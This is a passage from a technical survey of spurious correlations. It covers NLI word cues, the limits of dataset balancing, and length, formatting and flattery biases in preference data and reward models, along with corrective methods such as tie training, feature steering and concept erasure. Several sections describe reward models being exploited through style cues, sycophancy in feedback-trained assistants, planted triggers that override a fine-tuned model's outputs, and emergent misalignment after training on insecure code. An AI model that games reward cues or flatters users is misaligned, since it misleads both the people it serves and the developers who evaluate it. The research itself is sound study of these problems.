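Each of the words "was", "wasn't", "great" and "disappointing" appears once with each label, so none of them predicts the label on its own. Yet changing any one of them reverses the sentiment, so a z-statistic of zero doesn't mean that a model should ignore the word.

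The example also shows that a fully balanced dataset would be unnatural. If 10% of both positive and negative sentences contain a negation, "wasn't" is uninformative, but 90% of the sentences with "great" are positive. Balancing both words requires people to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". The correlation between "great" and positive sentiment arises here because people negate less than half of their sentences, whereas Gardner and colleagues had attributed correlations to human bias. In a richer language, the number of conditions needed for balance grows with the grammar.

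Eisenstein concludes that researchers should focus on words that predict the label even though the label does not depend on them. The z-statistic can find candidates, but deciding which of them the label depends on requires knowledge of the task. The main convenience of the original rule was that it did not require this knowledge.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, made a similar distinction and tested its consequences. They describe a feature by two probabilities:

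- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when something else replaces the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label in question.

The director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, so models should ignore it. Negation in NLI is often necessary, since removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" may change whether the sentence contradicts the premise. But it isn't sufficient, because many sentences with "not" are entailed. Models therefore have to use negation together with the rest of the sentence.

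To estimate necessity, the researchers had a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and then relabelled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The sample is tiny, but the gap between 0 and 0.7 is wide. The best-known NLI cues therefore seem to be necessary features, while many cues that researchers plant in experiments, such as an added token, are irrelevant ones.

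The difference matters when a method erases the cue from a model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones, and compared this cue with word overlap. Erasing the punctuation cue had little effect on accuracy, but erasing word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, the pairs the correction was supposed to help.

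They also measured how easily a probe could read each cue after various corrections, using the same compression measure as Mendelson and Belinkov, where a higher value means the cue is easier to read.

| Training method | Word overlap | Planted "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

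No correction made overlap harder to extract from the model's representations, which matches Mendelson and Belinkov's MultiNLI experiments and is expected of a necessary feature. Subsampling and group DRO made the irrelevant cue much harder to extract, as the theory predicts. The two methods that use a cue-only model barely changed how easily it could be extracted, so the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features doesn't fully explain the results.

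Testing for reliance on a necessary feature is also harder. A tester can swap one director's name for another and check that the prediction stays the same, but removing a negation should often change the prediction. The tester has to keep the feature and change the context, and the new context may cause errors of its own. RoBERTa large was right on 93.6% of the high-overlap pairs in MultiNLI that are not entailments, but on only 56.2% of such pairs in HANS. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and "probably", so part of the low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar instead of the overlap shortcut. This weakens the argument that a score far below 50% must come from the shortcut alone, although unfamiliar grammar does not explain why the errors all go in the same direction.

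A hate speech dataset shows how a developer might apply this distinction. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) proposes separate tests for whether a feature helps to predict the label and whether it is enough by itself. Offensive words should help, since they are relevant to hate speech, but they should not be enough by themselves. In a set of labelled tweets, the whole text gave a model 0.649 bits of information about the label, and the offensive words alone gave 0.563 bits. The rest of the text added only 0.086 bits, so whether the dataset passes depends on the tolerance the developer chooses.

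### How far should balancing go?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept for the sake of argument that context can override any word, and point out that it can also override any pair of words. Consider a training set with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label and the set meets the rule. But a model can memorise the four pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

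Balancing the pairs as well would remove this cue, but if "not good" appeared equally often with both labels, no model could learn from the data what it means. By the same logic, balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Gardner and colleagues stop at single words, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing at any intermediate level would remove all spurious correlations and keep enough of the signal.

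They also doubt that such a level would be desirable. Texts leave most of their context unstated, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. The default is sometimes wrong, but a reader without it would understand less. Training data that balances happy and unhappy recipients would give a model no evidence for this default. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as a link between a profession and a gender, where a default does more harm than good.

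They recommend adding more negation, sarcasm and metaphor to training data instead of balancing it, and letting models decline to answer. A sentiment classifier they tested labeled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. They also suggest replacing large training sets with a few examples in a prompt. This may not be enough, since GPT-3 relied less on the premise on MultiNLI when its prompt included solved examples.

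### Which disagreements can an experiment settle?

Whether "amazing" is a spurious cue depends mostly on how "spurious" is defined. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed how researchers use the term and found that very few rely on a formal causal definition. Some object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, others because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because it causes social harm. "Amazing" is relevant to sentiment, and people do use it as evidence, but it can fail on new data. No measurement can decide which standard is right. The choice depends on whether the developer wants to sort ordinary reviews or test whether a model understands unusual ones.

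Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested whether balancing words across labels makes models rely on them less. They weighted the SNLI training examples to bring the three labels closer to balance for 3,866 words at once, which reduced the average deviation of a label's share from one third from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa large and compared its accuracy on test examples where a strongly correlated word appears with its usual label and on examples where it appears with another label. The model was still more accurate when the word appeared with its usual label, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was less than one in a trillion. The evidence was weaker, though, than for models trained on the unweighted data.

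Word pairs may explain part of the remaining gap. In a random sample of 200 pairs, the average deviation rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points after the reweighting, much as Schwartz and Stanovsky had feared. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to cues. "Favorite" is nearly always neutral in SNLI because a photo caption rarely reveals what someone prefers, so the few examples with another label may be odd or mislabelled. The reweighting did appear to work on QNLI, a question-answering dataset with weaker cues, where the fine-tuned models no longer showed a significant gap. The experiment is therefore evidence against reweighting as a general solution, but it does not show that balancing always fails.

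Researchers can also test whether a correlated word does any harm, and in a later sentiment test such words proved harmless. Schwartz and Stanovsky support the claim that balancing destroys useful knowledge with examples, not an experiment. To test it, one could train one model on balanced data and another on an equally large random sample, then compare them on texts where the usual default is right and on texts where the context overrides it. The results of Wu and colleagues can't settle the question. Training on their filtered data lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI, but that would happen whether the model had lost useful defaults or only the cues that the test set shares with the training set.

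## 2022 to 2026: length, format and flattery in preference data

Since about 2022, developers have trained assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on preference data, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Language models usually write both responses, so the recipes that crowd workers used to write NLI hypotheses no longer matter. But annotators may favour longer answers, bullet points or agreement with the user even when these don't make a response better, and each of these features then becomes a label cue.

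Developers use preference data in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to score responses, then train the assistant to write responses that score highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the assistant on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Later comparisons did not find preference training consistently more or less prone to shortcuts than ordinary fine-tuning. But a shortcut in a reward model can do more damage than one in a classifier, because the assistant's training searches for high-scoring responses, including those that score well only because of a cue.

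### Another average loss

Reward models usually learn from the Bradley-Terry loss. If r is the reward for a response to prompt x, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss over n pairs is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ turns the difference in reward into the predicted probability that the annotator preferred y⁺. The loss is again a mean over examples, so it does not measure which features the rewards depend on. DPO uses the same loss, but its reward is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began.

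Suppose the preferred response in a pair has 300 words and the rejected one has 200. If the reward model scores them equally, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Adding 0.01 to the reward for every word makes the difference in reward 1, which raises the probability to 73% and lowers the loss to 0.31. The reward model can lower its loss this way without evaluating what either response says.

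Pairs in which the annotator chose the shorter response limit this effect. If the responses in every pair differ by 100 words and annotators chose the longer one 60% of the time, the length-only reward that minimizes the mean loss is about 0.004 per word. This reward lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, but it ranks the longer response first in every pair. It also gives a response with 1,000 extra words about 4 more points, which corresponds to a 98% predicted preference. A weak preference for length in the data can therefore become a strong incentive to write longer responses when an assistant's length is not limited.

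Real datasets have a cue of about this strength. Singhal and others found that annotators chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets (cited in Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Patterning in Practice*, 2026). Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

### Style against correctness

RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether reward models rely on length and formatting. Each response comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The better response is more detailed or more heavily formatted than the worse one in "Easy" pairs, has the same style in "Normal" pairs, and is less detailed or less formatted in "Hard" pairs.

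Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset of about 77,000 pairs. The table shows its accuracy on RM-Bench, where random guessing gives 50%.

| Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Maths | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Harmful requests to refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
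| Safe requests to answer | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| Overall | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The three columns use versions of the same answers, so harder subject matter cannot explain the differences. As with BERT on HANS, the scores far below 50% point to a systematic error. Style had little effect on harmful requests, where the reward model was almost always right when styles matched. It had a large effect on code, where the model was barely better than guessing even when styles matched. This fits the arithmetic in the first section, where a model follows the cue when the cue is more reliable than its reading of the text.

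Politeness can have a similar, smaller effect. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) added minor politeness markers to rejected responses, which lowered another reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%.

The best-known evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, comes from Sharma and others, who reported in 2023 that it persists in assistants trained with human feedback. Newer studies of preference data suggest that the reward for a pleasing tone depends on who is judging.

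### Finding the cues in a preference dataset

RM-Bench tests only the cues its creators chose. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to search a preference dataset without naming the cues first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a set of features of which only a few may be active at once. This restriction tends to produce features that a person can describe. The method works as follows:

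1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset, with four active in an average pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and have it describe the difference, for example "uses emojis". Keep the description only if a second language model, judging 300 other pairs from the description, agrees with the feature significantly more than chance.
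4. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the annotators' choices when length is held constant.

For feature j, the regression is

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are the numbers to be estimated. Only this last step uses the annotators' choices. The first three can therefore show how the responses differ before anyone pays for annotation.

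Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives examples from five of them. The effect is the change in how often a response wins when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (users compare chatbots) | Uses Markdown formatting | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
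| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Is optimistic and omits criticism | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM (contentious topics) | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

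Some preferences conflict between datasets. Reddit users favoured critical responses that stress negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them. Jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, which may cancel out some preferences or affect the assistant in unexpected ways.

Community Alignment annotators seem to have disfavoured responses that mentioned sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these reasonable choices could learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

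Formatting is harder to classify as a cue or a genuine preference. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. For people who find lists easier to read, formatting is part of quality. Formatting becomes misleading when it outweighs correctness, as in the Hard pairs of RM-Bench.

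In predicting annotators' choices, the features achieved on average about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the method could miss important cues in HH-RLHF. The regression also measures correlations in the data and doesn't show which ones a trained reward model uses.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests which features of a response affect a reward model's scores by editing the responses. The researchers train a language model to propose a behaviour that might explain why one response scored higher than another, then add that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring response's reward rises and the other's falls. For one reward model, their best explainer passed 48% of the time, compared with 36% for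 GPT-4o. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also rewrites responses, for example to replace jargon with plain words or to make a vague answer more specific at about the same length.

### Changing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to correct the LMArena data. Examples with large values of this feature usually paired a proper refusal of a harmful request with a compliant response, and users had overwhelmingly chosen the compliant one. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 examples where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B.

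The reward model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to favour unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly. Automated audits have since found shortcut cues in RewardBench 2 itself.

This correction differs from balancing an accidental cue, because many LMArena users did prefer the answers that complied. The method helped the researchers find which labels to change, but it could not determine which preferences an assistant should follow. They replaced the users' preference with their own judgment about safety.

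*RewardExplainer* describes a correction that adds examples instead. The method inserts a suspected cue, such as unnecessary detail, into rejected responses and leaves the preferred ones alone. The edit is meant to keep the correct preference unchanged, so the reward model trains on examples in which the cue appears in the worse response. *RewardExplainer* reports that this reduced exploitable errors and largely preserved general accuracy.

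### Taking length out of the reward

Length is easy to measure, so several methods control for it directly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe two of them. ODIN splits the reward into a part for quality and a part for length, and length-regularised DPO corrects for length in the training objective. The DPO version amounts to adding a length term to the difference in reward during training:

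$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-) + a\,(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)$$

|y| is the length of a response, and a sets the strength of the correction. This is a product of experts whose cue-only model uses only the length. In the example where annotators chose the longer response 60% of the time, setting a to about 0.004 per word makes the length term alone predict 60%. The pushes for and against the cue then cancel, as with "never" in the earlier example, so training doesn't favor learning it.

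Yang and colleagues object that such methods need someone to name the cue. Their alternative splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. The other part is meant to hold features such as length and flattery, and an adversarial objective removes information about the preference from it. They report better accuracy and less sensitivity to both cues.

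Another approach corrects the reward scores after training. Huang, Qiu and others (2025) published a calibration method that estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts the trend. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested it on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037.

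However, that figure pools responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, four state-of-the-art reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation between length and reward was stronger than before the correction. On maths problems, all five still favoured longer answers, so a single correction for length can be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. When the researchers generated several solutions to each maths problem and kept the one with the highest reward, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

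### Training on ties

Tie training adds pairs in which the responses are equally good but differ in a cue, with a coin flip deciding which counts as preferred. If m is the difference in reward, the average loss on such a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1. Rewarding length therefore increases the loss whenever the tied responses differ in length, but rewarding quality does not, because the responses are equal in quality.

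Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed how spurious cues gain weight in a simplified model whose reward is a weighted sum of features. A cue can gain weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if differences in the cue correlate with differences in quality. Both are properties of the data's distribution, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove the weight.

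Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ the mean squared difference in the cue between the responses of an ordinary pair, and τ the same quantity for ties. If the cue is unrelated to quality, ties multiply its weight by

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\,\tau}$$

If a quarter of the pairs are ties and τ is five times λ, the weight falls to 37.5% of its original value. Choosing ties with a large difference in the cue makes the correction stronger.

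Moya and colleagues then trained a language model to choose between invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on features such as price and distance, but irrelevant details such as the building's age and lobby size also predicted the preferred hotel during training. The table gives accuracy on new pairs.

| Test data | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Cues as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
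| Link between cues and value suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Link reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on the ordinary pairs, then selected the ties whose two responses differed most in reward under that model. A tie adds nothing to training if the model already gives both responses the same reward. On hotels with reversed cues, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, the preferred response was always the safer one, but the number of emojis also predicted it. With that cue reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

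In these experiments, the researchers could make ties because they had planted the cues or written the formula for a hotel's value. With natural responses, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good, and that judgment may have the same bias. The method's creators accept this limit in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about it. If careful judges choose the ties, training can correct errors that hasty judges make, but not errors that both make.

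Training on ties may also reduce performance on the main task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that it did so for ordinary DPO in translation and summarisation. They avoided the drop by changing the formula to allow ties as an outcome. The hotel experiment showed no such drop, but its task was much simpler.

### Editing features and reweighting pairs

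Sun and colleagues' method, SteerRM, corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses with Markdown and copy each one with only the formatting removed. They ran both versions through the reward model and used existing sparse autoencoders to split its activations into features. They selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting, and set them to zero whenever the model scored a response.

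The selection matters because formatting and content overlap in the activations. When the researchers instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain responses, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 67–71% to 48–60%. Features found in one reward model also transferred imperfectly to another, raising its Hard accuracy by 28.4 points but lowering its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%.

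Wang and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the weight of each training pair. They used susceptibilities, which estimate how the loss on a set of test pairs would respond if one training pair counted slightly more. Retraining the model once per pair would be far too expensive, so they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and measured how the losses varied together:

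$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_z - L\big]$$

Here φ is the loss on the test pairs, ℓ is the loss on training pair z, and L is the mean training loss. If versions of the model that do better on a training pair also tend to do worse on the Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should raise the Hard loss. The researchers used the susceptibilities of 74,508 pairs to calculate weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, then retrained the model with those weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected responses for those pairs.

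The table gives the changes in RM-Bench accuracy in percentage points. The second version of reweighting set separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six reward models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.4 |
| Reweighting, one target for all prompts | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Reweighting, separate targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |

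Some loss on Easy pairs is expected, because the reward model can no longer rely on style to identify the better response. But the gains from reweighting are partly due to Wang and colleagues using RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to test the result. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which they had also consulted when choosing their settings, fell by 1.4 points with one target and by 4.3 with separate targets.

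The largest side effect was on safe requests that the assistant should answer, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% with the single target. For these requests, the better response is a full answer and the worse one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with further training runs. The blanket correction for length had made the reward model worse at penalizing unnecessary refusals. Length can reflect quality, just as negation can be relevant in NLI, so a reward model has to assess it together with the content.

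### When another cue takes over

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one cue can redirect training towards another. They call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with RLHF and subtracted a per-token length penalty from the reward. The table compares results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
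|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm. How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt and that reward models favour the resulting confidence. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may also have removed reasoning that helped the model answer correctly, in which case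 much of the harm came from cutting useful text rather than from a new shortcut.

A length penalty could also encourage flattery if flattering responses tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. However, the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the RLHF experiment, so a correlation between two cues doesn't guarantee that penalizing one will make a model rely on the other.

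Tests on fixed responses, such as RM-Bench, cannot rule out substitution. Lamparth and colleagues proved this by constructing four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different starting models for the assistant. After training, the correction worked in one case, worked but strengthened another cue in a second, and failed in the other two. The test scores were the same in all four because the test data did not include the responses that the trained assistants would write. Such scores therefore can't guarantee that a correction will work, though the proof does not establish how often they are misleading in practice.

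The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve measured an improvement in the assistant's own responses but did not track other cues that might have grown stronger. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different assistants or select from their responses, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. This would detect a shift among those three cues but could miss a shift to an unmeasured one.

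## 2023 to 2026: removing shortcuts inside the fine-tuned model

SteerRM, described in the previous section, corrected a finished reward model by switching off some of its internal features. Since 2023, researchers have developed related methods for fine-tuned language models in general. Some erase a cue the developer already knows. Others search for the cue in the weight changes from fine-tuning, so nobody has to label it first. Most of the models studied are far larger than BERT, but planted cues can still determine their outputs.

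### Planted cues in larger models

Developers often fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the rank. The rank is often 64 or less, while W can have thousands of rows and columns, so LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning.

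Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted a single date into every training text of one class and none of the other. After LoRA fine-tuning, they inserted a date into all 25,000 test texts. When the training dates were in class 0 texts, the model assigned 24,686 test texts to class 0. When they were in class 1 texts, it assigned 24,488 to class 1. The base model split the test texts 14,003 to 10,997.

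This is an extreme case, because the date predicted the label perfectly in training. In milder versions, the researchers planted cues in only part of one class. They then measured how much more accurate the model was on texts with the cue planted as in training than on unaltered texts. When the cue was a single token, this gap grew with the LoRA rank. When dates made up a tenth of the text in half the examples, the gap usually shrank as the rank rose, falling from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64 for a model with 22 million parameters. Larger models were not reliably protected. Llama 3 8B had a gap of about one point at every rank, but a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points.

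In the researchers' own results, the small model's gap at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000, although they conclude that longer training does not help either. Their main experiments compare only different LoRA ranks, so they do not show that LoRA is more prone to shortcuts than full fine-tuning.

### Supervised and preference training compared

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of training on data with planted patterns. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given correct response. DPO, introduced in the previous section, learns from preference pairs. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

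They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table gives accuracy on broader test data, averaged over the three models, for five of the nine patterns.

| Task and planted pattern | Supervised, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: the answer lies between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
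| Maths: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a passage: the answer is never near the start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a passage: the correct response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

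Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference training is often more robust in maths, while supervised fine-tuning holds up better on questions about a passage. But the methods already differ by similar amounts when only 10% of the examples contain the pattern. The changes from 10% to 90% are better evidence about shortcuts, and they support the opposite conclusion. Supervised fine-tuning lost nothing in maths, but it lost 35.7 and 11.9 points on the last two tasks, where DPO lost 2.5 and 0.4.

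Even this does not establish that DPO resists shortcuts. Supervised training used a learning rate almost seven times as high and made three passes over the data instead of one, so it may have changed the models more. The planted words and dates hardly affected any method. The large losses came from data that covered too narrow a range of answers or passages.

### Erasing a known direction

A linear probe can often read a cue from a model's activations, which suggests a direct correction: change the activations until no linear probe can. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for this. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) presents it, the method replaces a representation x with

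$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the mean representation and Σ describes how its features vary together. Read from right to left, the formula centres x, rescales it so that all directions vary equally, uses P to pick out the part that varies with the cue, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it from x. For a cue that is either present or absent, P covers at most one direction. After this correction, no linear classifier can predict the cue from the representation better than one that always gives the same answer. Of all corrections that achieve this with a linear map and a shift, LEACE changes the representations least on average.

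A simpler variant applies when the developer knows whether each text contains the cue. It moves the average representation of texts with the cue, m₁, and of texts without it, m₀, to the same point:

$$x' = x - (m_1 - m_0)(z - p)$$

z is 1 for texts with the cue and 0 for the others, and p is the share of texts with the cue.

In the worked example from the first section, 95% of the pairs with "never" are contradictions. Suppose the network has read all the sentences correctly and has a feature that is 1 for every contradiction and 0 for every entailment. Because the cue and the label are correlated, this feature averages 0.95 for pairs with the word and 0.05 for pairs without it. Erasing "never" therefore subtracts 0.45 from the feature for pairs with the word and adds 0.45 for the others.

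| | With "never" | Without "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Entailment | −0.45 | 0.45 |

Both columns now average 0.5 when weighted by the number of pairs, so the guarantee holds. A threshold at 0.5 still separates the labels, but the 950 ordinary pairs are only 0.05 away from it, down from 0.5. Among contradictions, the feature now exactly separates pairs that contain "never" from those that don't, which it did not do before. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes LEACE's guarantee, which covers all texts together, from a stricter one that holds separately within each label. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant that keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label.

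The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers either, so if the cue is erased in an early layer, later layers may still recover it. As Joshi and colleagues found with word overlap, erasing a cue that the task needs can also hurt accuracy on the examples the correction is meant to help.

### Naming cues from a classifier's weights

LEACE starts from a known cue. BEE, which Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, produces a list of suspected ones:

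1. Convert the training texts into embeddings with a pretrained model, and train a linear classifier on them. The weights for each class start out as the embedding of the class's name.
2. Extract common words and phrases from the texts, and have a language model discard those related to any class.
3. Score each remaining phrase c for each class k by comparing its embedding M(c) with the trained weights w.
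4. Rank the phrases and cut the list off where the scores bend most sharply.

The score is

$$s_{k}(c) = w_k^{\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} M(c)$$

Training moves the classifier's weights away from the class name. If the weights end up close to a phrase unrelated to the class, the classifier has probably learned that phrase as a shortcut. Unlike tests based on a model's errors, this check works even if the data contain no examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong class.

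In reports on chest X-rays, BEE linked "chest examination" to the class "no finding". Reports of disease name the disease, while reports on healthy patients tend to mention the examination. When Păduraru and colleagues added the phrase to every report, the classifier recognised 2.2% fewer of the reports with a finding, so it did rely on the shortcut, but only weakly.

They also tested a correction on CivilComments after removing all the exceptions from the training data. Group DRO can't help here because the rare groups are empty, and its worst-group accuracy was 18.7%, against 18.6% for average-loss training. A penalty that kept the weights of both classes equally close to each suspected phrase raised it to 31.3%, which is still worse than guessing. With randomly chosen phrases the figure was 19.1%, so the choice of phrases mattered.

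The list for "offensive" comments includes "troll" and "hate", which many people would consider good evidence of toxicity. BEE uses the language model in step 2 to decide which correlations are spurious, so the dispute over that question remains. For text, the method also examines a linear classifier on fixed embeddings. The main evidence that the cues it finds mislead other trained networks comes from images. For example, adding firemen to pictures of peafowl made an image model classify most of them as fire trucks.

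### When the cue is a persona

Not all cues are words. In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that it affected about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and 5% of those of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model.

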